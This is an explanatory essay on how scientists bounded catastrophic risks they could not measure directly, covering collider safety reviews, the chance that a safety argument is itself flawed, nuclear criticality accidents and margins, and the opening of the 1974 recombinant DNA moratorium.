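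Jaffe and colleagues dismissed black holes more quickly. On a generous estimate, gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10²² times too weak to form one, and they wrote that for the foreseeable future, accelerators that came anywhere near the required strength were "a pipe dream". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the colliding gold nuclei, each 7 femtometres in radius, would have to squeeze all their energy into a region 10³⁴ times smaller than a femtometre.

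Advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions that one of the four, Frank Wilczek, had used to rule out black holes at accelerators, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes. The earlier arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a theory of gravity that might not hold at those distances.

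Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by emitting radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly, so the LHC's reviewers also had to consider what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

### The argument from cosmic rays

The physicists did not want to rely only on theories about objects nobody had seen, so they looked for places where similar collisions already happen. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can provide. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) sets out the comparison in numbers.

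The LHC's designers meant it to collide protons carrying 7 trillion electronvolts (7 TeV) each. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match this, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Such a ray strikes a given square centimetre of the Earth only about once every 600,000 years, but over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years that comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC's two largest experiments were expected to produce about 10¹⁷ each. Cosmic rays have therefore already repeated the LHC's entire programme about 100,000 times on Earth, about a billion times on the Sun, and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

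If the LHC had a substantial chance of destroying the Earth, planets and stars should be vanishing all the time. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the dangerous particle would be.

The cosmic-ray argument has a flaw, which the reviewers recognised. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so a heavy new particle may be left moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. When a cosmic ray hits something stationary, the products fly on at close to the speed of light and might pass through the Earth or break up before doing any harm.

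### Patching it for strangelets

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-bearing rock directly. Over 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ pairs of iron nuclei have collided there at energies that earlier accelerators had reached, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. To derive a limit for RHIC, they had to make assumptions about how fast any strangelets would move, how many would survive being slowed by rock, and whether iron nuclei would produce them about as readily as gold nuclei.

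In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) made the least favourable assumption about speed, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the colliding pair. In that case, all those made at RHIC would survive and all those made on the Moon would break up, so the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since some of those collisions leave slow products. Stars would sweep up these strangelets while forming and would then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, from which they calculated that the chance of disaster at RHIC was at most about 2 in 100 million over ten years.

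Even that limit had a gap, because a strangelet that lasted for more than a ten-millionth of a second, but for much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do its damage on Earth but decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that in the worst case there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They considered the loopholes contrived and said that they themselves relied mainly on theory.

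In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, deliberately playing devil's advocate, pointed out a simpler loophole. If only collisions between two gold nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon would provide no limit, whatever their speed. Later data partly answered this. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues report that the model that fitted the gold collisions fitted these too.

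### Patching it for black holes

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed that microscopic black holes do not evaporate, contrary to nearly all expert opinion. Charged black holes would lose energy as they passed through matter, so the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Since both bodies have survived, charged black holes must be harmless. But neutral ones would pass straight through both.

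They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusual short-range strength to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The ranges overlap, so any distance that would put the Earth in danger is ruled out by the survival of those white dwarfs.

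Neutron stars provided extra evidence, but the argument from them needed a separate fix because their magnetic fields slow or deflect many cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano instead counted the black holes that would be made by cosmic rays hitting a companion star and by neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect.

### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

The Earth's survival is the weakest evidence of safety, even though it seems the most direct. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long, safe history whether planet-destroying disasters were rare or common. This is called an observer selection effect.

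Evidence from other bodies mostly avoids the problem, because astronomers would still be alive to notice if a distant white dwarf vanished. Vacuum decay is the exception because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them. The RHIC review estimated that 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and concluded that the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay was below 2 in 10³⁶. That figure counted our survival as evidence of safety without correcting for the fact that we could not have observed any other outcome.

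Tegmark and Bostrom's repair uses the Earth's age. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike any given place less than once in a billion years on average. The RHIC review suggested that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

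Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's age is informative only about disasters that can also stop planets from forming, such as vacuum decay. An asteroid can only sterilise a planet that already exists. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, which could be as low as ten on the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions.

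### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom closed this gap. For Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the episode illustrates a general problem. A safety report can only estimate the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people actually care about is

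P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The first half covers the case where the report is right and the second half the case where it is wrong.

Their worked example uses illustrative numbers. Suppose the reported risk of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term of the formula is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the reported risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

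This makes extremely small estimates hard to interpret. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. The overall risk could be that low only if the second half of the formula were also that low, and nobody has a record of being right that reliably.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds:

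- Theory: in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactivity was helping to keep it warm.
- Model: the theory is adequate, but scientists leave out something important when they apply it.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

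Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The argument from exploding stars took about 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the 2 in 100 million that the argument was meant to establish.

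The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a flaw in the argument does not make the danger real. In the case of strangelets, the odd assumptions that invalidate the limit from the Moon do not make strangelets easier to produce. A physicist could therefore reasonably choose a figure far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues reply that somebody has to argue for that figure. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They see no basis for assuming this without further work.

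They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil might destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are a harder case because physicists can describe how one might destroy the world, even though they think it almost certainly cannot.

### Castle Bravo

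Designers at Los Alamos made a serious model error in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as if it would contribute nothing. Very fast neutrons also produce tritium by splitting lithium-7. The designers understood the theory, as Ord and colleagues note, but they left this reaction out of their model, even though they were working in a hard science with lives at stake.

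Castle Bravo is an imperfect parallel to the collider reviews because its designers were making a best estimate of the yield. LA-602 and the later collider reviews were meant to exaggerate the danger wherever there was doubt. This approach protects against getting a known quantity wrong, but not against leaving out a reaction.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Even a correct upper limit on the risk is useful only if people know how low it needs to be. The first version of the RHIC review described upper limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such numbers.

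Kent later guessed at how the mistake had happened. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible, so the fact that it has survived seems very reassuring. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made an average of only about one dangerous strangelet there in the Moon's whole history, with a 37 per cent chance of making none. The Moon's survival therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size.

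Kent converted the limits into expected deaths by multiplying each by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table uses the revised figures.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
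| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |

These are ceilings, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. The question was whether the ceilings alone were low enough, as both groups of physicists had originally suggested. Kent thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British policy on nuclear waste set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of killing a handful of people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a maximum annual risk of about 10⁻¹⁵, or much less if future generations count. By that standard, the one-in-a-trillion figure that Tegmark and Bostrom later called "reassuringly small" was a thousand times too high.

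In response, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring phrases, thanked Kent, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but they maintained that theory alone ruled out a disaster. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. People involved in policy at both laboratories discussed whether an artificial risk might be acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replied that a natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

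Kent was right about the arithmetic, and De Rújula's objection is hard to defend, since regulators routinely weigh both a hazard's probability and the number of people it could kill. But Kent's criticism applied only to the limits drawn from astronomy, not to whether the theoretical case was good enough on its own. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to take part. That would have given the laboratories the stopping rule they never had.

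### What checking can add

Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in CERN's own theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the black hole study the review relied on. The courts did not provide an independent check either. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that every lawsuit against the LHC had failed on jurisdiction before any judge ruled on the science.

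Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. Kent had in effect taken on the second team's role unasked. Outsiders can catch critics' mistakes too. Kent's paper overstated one of the RHIC limits by a factor of two, and the error went uncorrected until 2015, when Johnson, a law professor, queried the figure.

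Separate arguments can help more than repeated calculations, provided they do not share a weakness. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If both depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and a third argument that uses the same assumption cannot bring the risk below that level.

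The argument that black holes made at the LHC would not be dangerous holds up well even if some of the theory behind it is wrong. If Hawking was wrong about evaporation, the similar process that would strip a black hole of its charge probably fails too. The Earth and Sun would then stop the black holes that cosmic rays make, and their survival would be evidence that such black holes are harmless. If that reasoning is also wrong, the evidence from white dwarfs remains, and it depends mostly on astronomy and well-tested physics. The safety argument for strangelets is weaker, because the limits from the Moon and from exploding stars both depend on assumptions about how an unknown kind of matter behaves.

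RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without causing a catastrophe. That is good evidence against a high risk, but little evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000, which the Earth would very probably have survived too. A more powerful machine also needs a new analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) begins one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

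Checking cannot guarantee that somebody will think of the missing reaction. The cosmic-ray argument offers some protection even if nobody does, because it can cover unimagined particles, as long as similar collisions happen in nature and leave traces that astronomers can see. Tegmark and Bostrom note that their limit does not apply to disasters that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war and engineered microorganisms.

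## How do nuclear laboratories set margins against errors they cannot identify?

People who process enriched uranium or plutonium must avoid accidentally reaching criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Engineers calculate how close each tank and container comes to criticality, then add a safety margin in case the calculation contains errors nobody has found. They can choose a sensible margin because physicists have repeatedly brought uranium and plutonium to criticality on purpose and compared the results with their calculations.

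The physicists who began these experiments at Los Alamos assembled many of them by hand. Two died, in 1945 and 1946, before the laboratory stopped the practice.

### Why the last step is the dangerous one

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, other materials absorb some, and some split more nuclei. K-effective is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. At 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and the chain dies away. At 1 the chain sustains itself, and above 1 it grows.

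Anything that keeps neutrons from escaping raises k-effective. Adding metal does this, and so does surrounding the metal with a reflector, a layer that sends neutrons back. An experimenter's hands reflect a few neutrons. Water reflects neutrons and also slows them, which makes them more likely to cause fission.

Physicists cannot read k-effective directly, but they can put a steady source of neutrons in an assembly and count how many come out. Below criticality, each source neutron leads on average to a total of

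M = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, where k is k-effective. M is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Because M rises so steeply, experimenters plot 1/M, which falls towards zero as the assembly nears criticality. After adding each piece, they extend the line to estimate how much more they can add. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), Enrico Fermi used a plot of this kind to predict which layer of uranium would start the first reactor, in Chicago.

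A warning that a chain reaction is growing is useful only if an operator has time to act on it. Nearly all the neutrons from a fission appear at once, and in solid metal they may cause the next fission within about a hundred-millionth of a second. A tiny fraction appear seconds later, as the fission fragments decay. *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (Paxton, 1978) explains that these delayed neutrons make it possible to control a reactor. When k-effective is only just above 1, the chain reaction cannot grow without them, so it grows slowly enough for an operator to respond.

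If k-effective rises a little further, the assembly becomes prompt critical: the immediate neutrons can sustain the chain reaction on their own. If those neutrons alone caused 1.001 new fissions per fission, the reaction in metal would double about every seven millionths of a second.

A tiny change can take a reaction from controllable to prompt critical. In a 1956 experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a wide, shallow tank of uranium solution, the difference was about one millimetre of depth. When the reaction began to speed up, the emergency system dropped a neutron-absorbing sheet of cadmium into the tank. The sheet probably set off a burst of fission by making waves that briefly heaped the solution into a prompt-critical shape.

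Such bursts end quickly because the heat makes metal expand or liquid bubble, which lets more neutrons escape. This limits the energy released, but it does not protect anyone standing beside them.

### How assembly by hand ended

In early 1945, physicists at Los Alamos deliberately exceeded prompt criticality for about a hundredth of a second at a time. They dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger stack, and it fell out the other side before the reaction could grow too large. They called this "tickling the tail of the dragon", and the apparatus became known as the Dragon. According to Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, they stood behind a concrete wall and released the slug with a cord, so they clearly understood the danger.

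A typical burst produced about 10¹¹ fissions. The physicists made the bursts steadily larger, and on 11 February 1945 one produced 6 × 10¹⁵. The uranium blistered and the stack swelled by an eighth of an inch. The burst injured nobody, and nobody at the time regarded it as an accident.

In June, experimenters placed 35 kilograms of enriched uranium in a plastic box inside a tank and began filling the tank with water. The box leaked, and the uranium went critical before the tank was full. There was no emergency shutdown. The reaction stopped because water boiled inside the box and the level in the tank fell. People nearby received nonlethal radiation doses, and the laboratory used the uranium again three days later.

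On the night of 21 August, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons, around a 6.2-kilogram sphere of plutonium. The only other person there was a security guard. The neutron counters showed that the next brick would probably take the assembly past criticality. As Daghlian pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the stack. He pushed it off, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation, and he died 28 days later. The burst produced about 10¹⁶ fissions, which release roughly enough energy to bring a litre of water to the boil.

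The measurement had worked, and Daghlian had heeded it. But a single dropped brick was enough to cross the distance that remained.

The laboratory changed little in response. The only new procedure Malenfant records is a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. In April 1946 the work moved to Pajarito Canyon, a more isolated site, but Paxton notes that experimenters still assembled urgent experiments by hand.

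On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin, who led the group, was at the new site with the same plutonium sphere. A colleague who planned to run experiments while Slotin was away asked for a demonstration. Raemer Schreiber, a physicist working in the room, wrote in a report a week later that Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". Slotin lowered a hollow beryllium shell over the sphere, holding up one edge with a screwdriver. The shell slipped, and Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the shell off at once. He died nine days later, and the seven other people exposed survived.

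The physicist Philip Morrison called Slotin's experiment the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" in a letter reproduced in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Malenfant, who wrote up the early accidents in the form of a modern incident report, blames managers for not introducing effective controls after the previous ones. Schreiber did not think Slotin had been criminally negligent. The counters were running, Slotin had provided wedges to catch the shell, and the work nominally followed the rules. Nobody objected, although several people in the room knew enough to do so.

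These judgements are compatible. If Schreiber was right, the laboratory's own rules allowed the experiment, which reflects worse on the laboratory than one physicist's carelessness would. Wartime pressure helps explain the accidents before August 1945, but not a demonstration improvised nine months after the war ended.

Schreiber doubted that new rules alone would prevent another accident. He wanted several people to review each plan, any of whom could veto it, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also thought that anyone who "ceases to be nervous about the work" should move to another job. He favoured remote control, but warned that a remote assembly without a very fast shutdown could have produced a much larger burst. Slotin had stopped this reaction by hand, and no automatic device Schreiber had seen at Los Alamos could have stopped it in time.

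### A halt with a clear restart condition

After the accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had a suitable remote-control facility, a restart condition that anyone could check. Experiments resumed in April 1947, eleven months after the accident, with the operators in a control room a quarter of a mile away.

New rules for the building required operators to predict criticality from measurements made safely below it, add material slowly enough for a person to react, and follow written procedures. Each assembly needed two independent devices that could stop a chain reaction. People could still work beside an assembly if it could become critical only through several independent and improbable accidents at once.

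The restart condition moved people out of range without requiring anyone to show that accidents had become less likely. The feared accidents continued, but the safeguard worked. Paxton counts eight occasions by 1978 when remotely operated assemblies at the site unintentionally became prompt critical or went further past that point than planned. One left an assembly called Lady Godiva too warped and corroded to use again. Yet the group received an award for 25 years of work, or 1.5 million hours, without a disabling injury.

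The order applied only to Los Alamos. Critical experiments killed five more people in the Soviet Union and Russia between 1968 and 1997. Two of them were killed by a 1971 accident at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute. They had entered the room after an experiment, and their supervisor ordered the water drained through the emergency valve instead of the slow one. The plate under the fuel rods sagged, and the rods fanned out into a far more reactive arrangement.

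### How engineers measure the errors they can find

The remote experiments also gave physicists a way to check their calculations. Lady Godiva was a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium, and its simple shape made it easy to model. If a computer code calculated a k-effective of 0.99 for an assembly that was exactly critical, the result was 0.01 too low.

Plants use the same idea to set their limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (June 2006) describes how the agency's staff should judge the results at plants that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel.

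Engineers first choose critical experiments that resemble the operation they want to assess and run their code on each one. The average difference between the calculated and true values is the code's bias. If the code gives an average of 0.992 for experiments whose true value was 1, it makes dangerous arrangements look slightly safer than they are, so the engineers subtract 0.008 from their limit. If the code errs in the other direction, they are not allowed to raise the limit.

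The engineers must also estimate how uncertain the bias is, because the code's results scatter, the original experimenters measured their materials imperfectly, and there may be only a few suitable experiments. In this example, the uncertainty might be 0.007. Reviewers look closely at any experiment the engineers left out because it did not fit, since the mismatch may reflect a real weakness in the code.

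Next, the engineers define the range of conditions that the experiments cover, such as how enriched the uranium is, how much hydrogen is mixed with it and how fast the neutrons move. They have some reason to trust the bias within that range. They must allow for more uncertainty outside it, and if they need to go more than 10 per cent beyond it, they should find more experiments.

Finally, they subtract the minimum margin of subcriticality, an allowance for errors that nobody has identified or can easily measure. With a typical value of 0.05, the highest k-effective allowed in this illustrative example is

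1 − 0.008 − 0.007 − 0.05 = 0.935.

The operation's calculated value plus its uncertainty must not exceed this limit. A tank at 0.925 with an uncertainty of 0.005 would pass, but one at 0.932 with the same uncertainty would not. The allowance for unidentified errors is more than three times the two measured corrections combined.

### How large should the last margin be?

Nobody can calculate the right allowance for an unknown error, and some in the industry call this allowance the "arbitrary margin". The figure of 0.05 comes largely from precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had generally accepted it for plants handling low-enriched uranium without asking for a detailed justification. The 2006 guidance kept that figure for plants that had tested their code to the industry's standards, had enough similar experiments and used familiar materials and processes. It gave no general figure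 for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and left reviewers to decide case by case.

A company that wants a smaller margin has to provide more evidence. It might show that its experiments are almost identical to its operation, or cite sources other than the code, such as published measurements, that also show the operation is safe. It can also point to pessimistic assumptions already in its model, such as ignoring steel that would absorb neutrons or assuming that a solution has the most dangerous possible concentration. These assumptions often provide an extra safety margin of several hundredths in k-effective, but the company can count them only if it will keep using them for the life of the plant.

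The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives two reasons why the margin should not go below 0.02, however good the evidence. Physicists generally know the underlying nuclear data to within 1 or 2 per cent at best, and users have occasionally found mistakes in the codes that changed k-effective by about as much. In 2005, for instance, the regulator warned that the KENO V.a code might be handling some shapes wrongly. A plant with a margin of 0.05 could stay subcritical despite an undiscovered error of 1 or 2 per cent.

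The regulator also refuses to accept a purely statistical argument for the margin. Some companies had argued that the margin must be large enough because two statistical methods gave consistent limits. But statistics can only describe errors that show up in the data, so more sophisticated methods will not detect a mistake that every calculation shares and the chosen experiments do not reveal.

Companies face commercial pressure to shrink the margin because it limits how much material a plant can store and process. Better computers can also reduce protection. Engineers used to simplify their models and make pessimistic assumptions to be safe. Newer models are more realistic, which makes the calculations more accurate but removes protection that nobody had formally counted. A company that adopts a more realistic model and a smaller margin together therefore loses more protection than the reduction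 in the margin alone.

The margin should grow as an operation moves away from the tested range. An effect too small to notice in the experiments may matter in the new conditions. If the operation contains a material that the experiments did not include, no test has checked the data for that material.

Wartime measurements show how wrong extrapolation can be. Before Los Alamos had enough uranium for a bare sphere to go critical, physicists measured M for smaller spheres, the largest weighing about 14 or 15 kilograms. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* uses these measurements to estimate the critical mass of pure uranium-235. The smaller spheres gave widely scattered answers. The largest gave the best estimate, 50.8 ± 2.5 kilograms, but the modern figure is 46.4. The estimate was nearly 10 per cent too high, which is the dangerous direction, and the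 error was larger than the stated uncertainty.

Lady Godiva, which reached criticality, gives a critical mass of about 45.6 kilograms after adjustment for its density and enrichment. This is within 2 per cent of the modern figure, but the agreement is partly circular because physicists have adjusted the modern data to match Lady Godiva.

### Two unlikely changes

The minimum margin covers mistakes in the calculation, but not a worker putting too much uranium in a tank or a pipe leaking. To guard against those, the industry relies on the double contingency principle, which requires that a criticality accident be possible only if at least two unlikely, independent changes occur together.

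A system's k-effective does not show how easily an accident could happen. Dry uranium oxide powder in a large vessel may be far below criticality, yet reach it if someone lets water in. The powder therefore needs more protection than natural uranium in ordinary water, whose k-effective can be close to 1 but never exceed it.

A plant might protect the powder by keeping water pipes out of the room and limiting how much each vessel can hold, so that neither a leak nor an overfilled vessel could cause an accident alone. The two protections must be independent; one worker relying on a wrong label should not be able to defeat both.

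An accident at the Soviet Union's Mayak plant in December 1965 shows how a mass limit can fail because of one wrong number. A supervisor sent batch 1726, a uranium-bearing residue, to furnaces meant only for material containing less than 1 per cent uranium. The laboratory found that the batch was 44 per cent uranium but did not pass on the result. When an operator telephoned to ask for it, someone gave the figure for batch 1826, which was 0.32 per cent. The operator wrote this on the container and the next day loaded about 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. A chain reaction started and died away eleven times before an engineer dropped in a ball of cadmium foil. No one received a serious dose of radiation.

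A larger margin in k-effective would not have helped much, because the vessel held seven times the permitted amount. A vessel too narrow for its contents to become critical might have helped, because more neutrons would escape through its sides regardless of its label. Within about three years, the plant had replaced most of the equipment with vessels shaped this way.

### What the accident record shows

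*A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) covers 60 accidents. Of these, 38 happened during critical experiments or work with research reactors, and 22 in processing plants, where nobody intended to approach criticality. The plant accidents killed nine people. Thirteen of these accidents were in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan.

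All but one of the plant accidents involved liquids or slurries, which can leak, collect in unexpected places and take the shape of whatever holds them. None involved material in storage or transport. The reviewers found that every accident had several causes. They judged the main one to be human actions, such as ignoring procedures, mishearing instructions and pouring solutions into vessels of unsafe shape. Equipment failure played at most a minor part. Managers and regulators shared responsibility. Regulators had not visited the US plant at Wood River Junction in the 131 days between its opening and its accident in 1964.

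None of the 22 accidents resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. This is good evidence for the way the industry treats calculations, but it cannot show how large the final margin needs to be, because a smaller one might also have been enough. It also suggests that reducing a margin from 0.05 to 0.04 would usually matter less than losing track of what is in a tank.

Accident counts also show that a good early record can be misleading. During roughly the first decade of work with significant amounts of uranium and plutonium, plants reported no accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues think this was probably because the plants handled little material. From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, as production grew, Russia and the United States each had about one accident a year. The rate then fell to roughly one a decade.

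The reviewers attribute the fall to safer vessel shapes, specialist safety staff, better data and written standards. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of their unsafe vessels, despite the cost and the loss of production. These changes overlapped, so no one can tell from the record how much each one helped. The last accident in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in Japan in 1999, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020).

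### What the method depends on

Criticality is unusual among dangerous states because people can reach it safely. Operators a quarter of a mile away are safe even if an experiment goes wrong, and the damage is small enough that they can try again. Paxton reports that Lady Godiva produced about 1,000 prompt-critical bursts, nearly all on purpose. Each critical experiment gives a known answer to compare with the code's result, so it can expose an error that nobody suspected. LA-602 also expressed the distance from a self-sustaining reaction as a number, the safety factor, but nobody could heat a large volume of air until that factor fell to 1 to check the calculation.

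The method also depends on having a single quantity to measure. K-effective combines the effects of shape, material, reflectors and neutron speed, so engineers can compare a tank of solution with a stack of metal and apply a limit to each. Without such a quantity, people in AI or any other field can still be cautious, but they cannot say how far they are from danger or whether a change has brought them closer.

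Engineers needed experience to choose the last margin. The lower limit of 0.02 reflects the size of mistakes people had already found in nuclear data and computer codes. It assumes that hidden mistakes are about the same size, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admits that it cannot entirely rule out larger ones. A new field has no record of past mistakes to guide its first choice of margin.

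## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium stop, and why was it lifted?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, but they had no measure like k-effective for how dangerous the results might be. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. As far as anyone knows, everybody did. Nobody had measured the danger by the time scientists lifted the moratorium seven months later, but they had agreed on how to keep the altered bacteria inside the laboratory, and they lifted it for that reason.

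### From a student's experiment to a public letter

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids, separate from their main chromosome. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes how biologists use them. They cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, cut DNA from another cell in the same way, and mix the pieces so that some join. The other cell can come from any species, such as a fly, a frog or a human. The biologists then put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. The added piece is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

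The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which biologists had studied extensively. But some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A laboratory strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and spread that gene through people's intestines. A gene for resisting an antibiotic might reach a dangerous microbe and make the drug useless against it. Scientists had no evidence that either would happen, but they couldn't rule it out.

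Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned the first experiment to cause alarm. In December 1970 she began preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into E. coli. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, but millions of people had received it in contaminated early polio vaccines in the 1950s without apparent harm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that when Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, immediately objected.

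Berg was annoyed at first, but asked other scientists what they thought. His laboratory built the combined molecule in 1972 but never put it into bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the participants' recollections of the decision. The virologist David Baltimore, who discussed it with Berg, said they thought the probability of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Mertz did not want to be responsible for even a one in 10³⁰ chance of harm.

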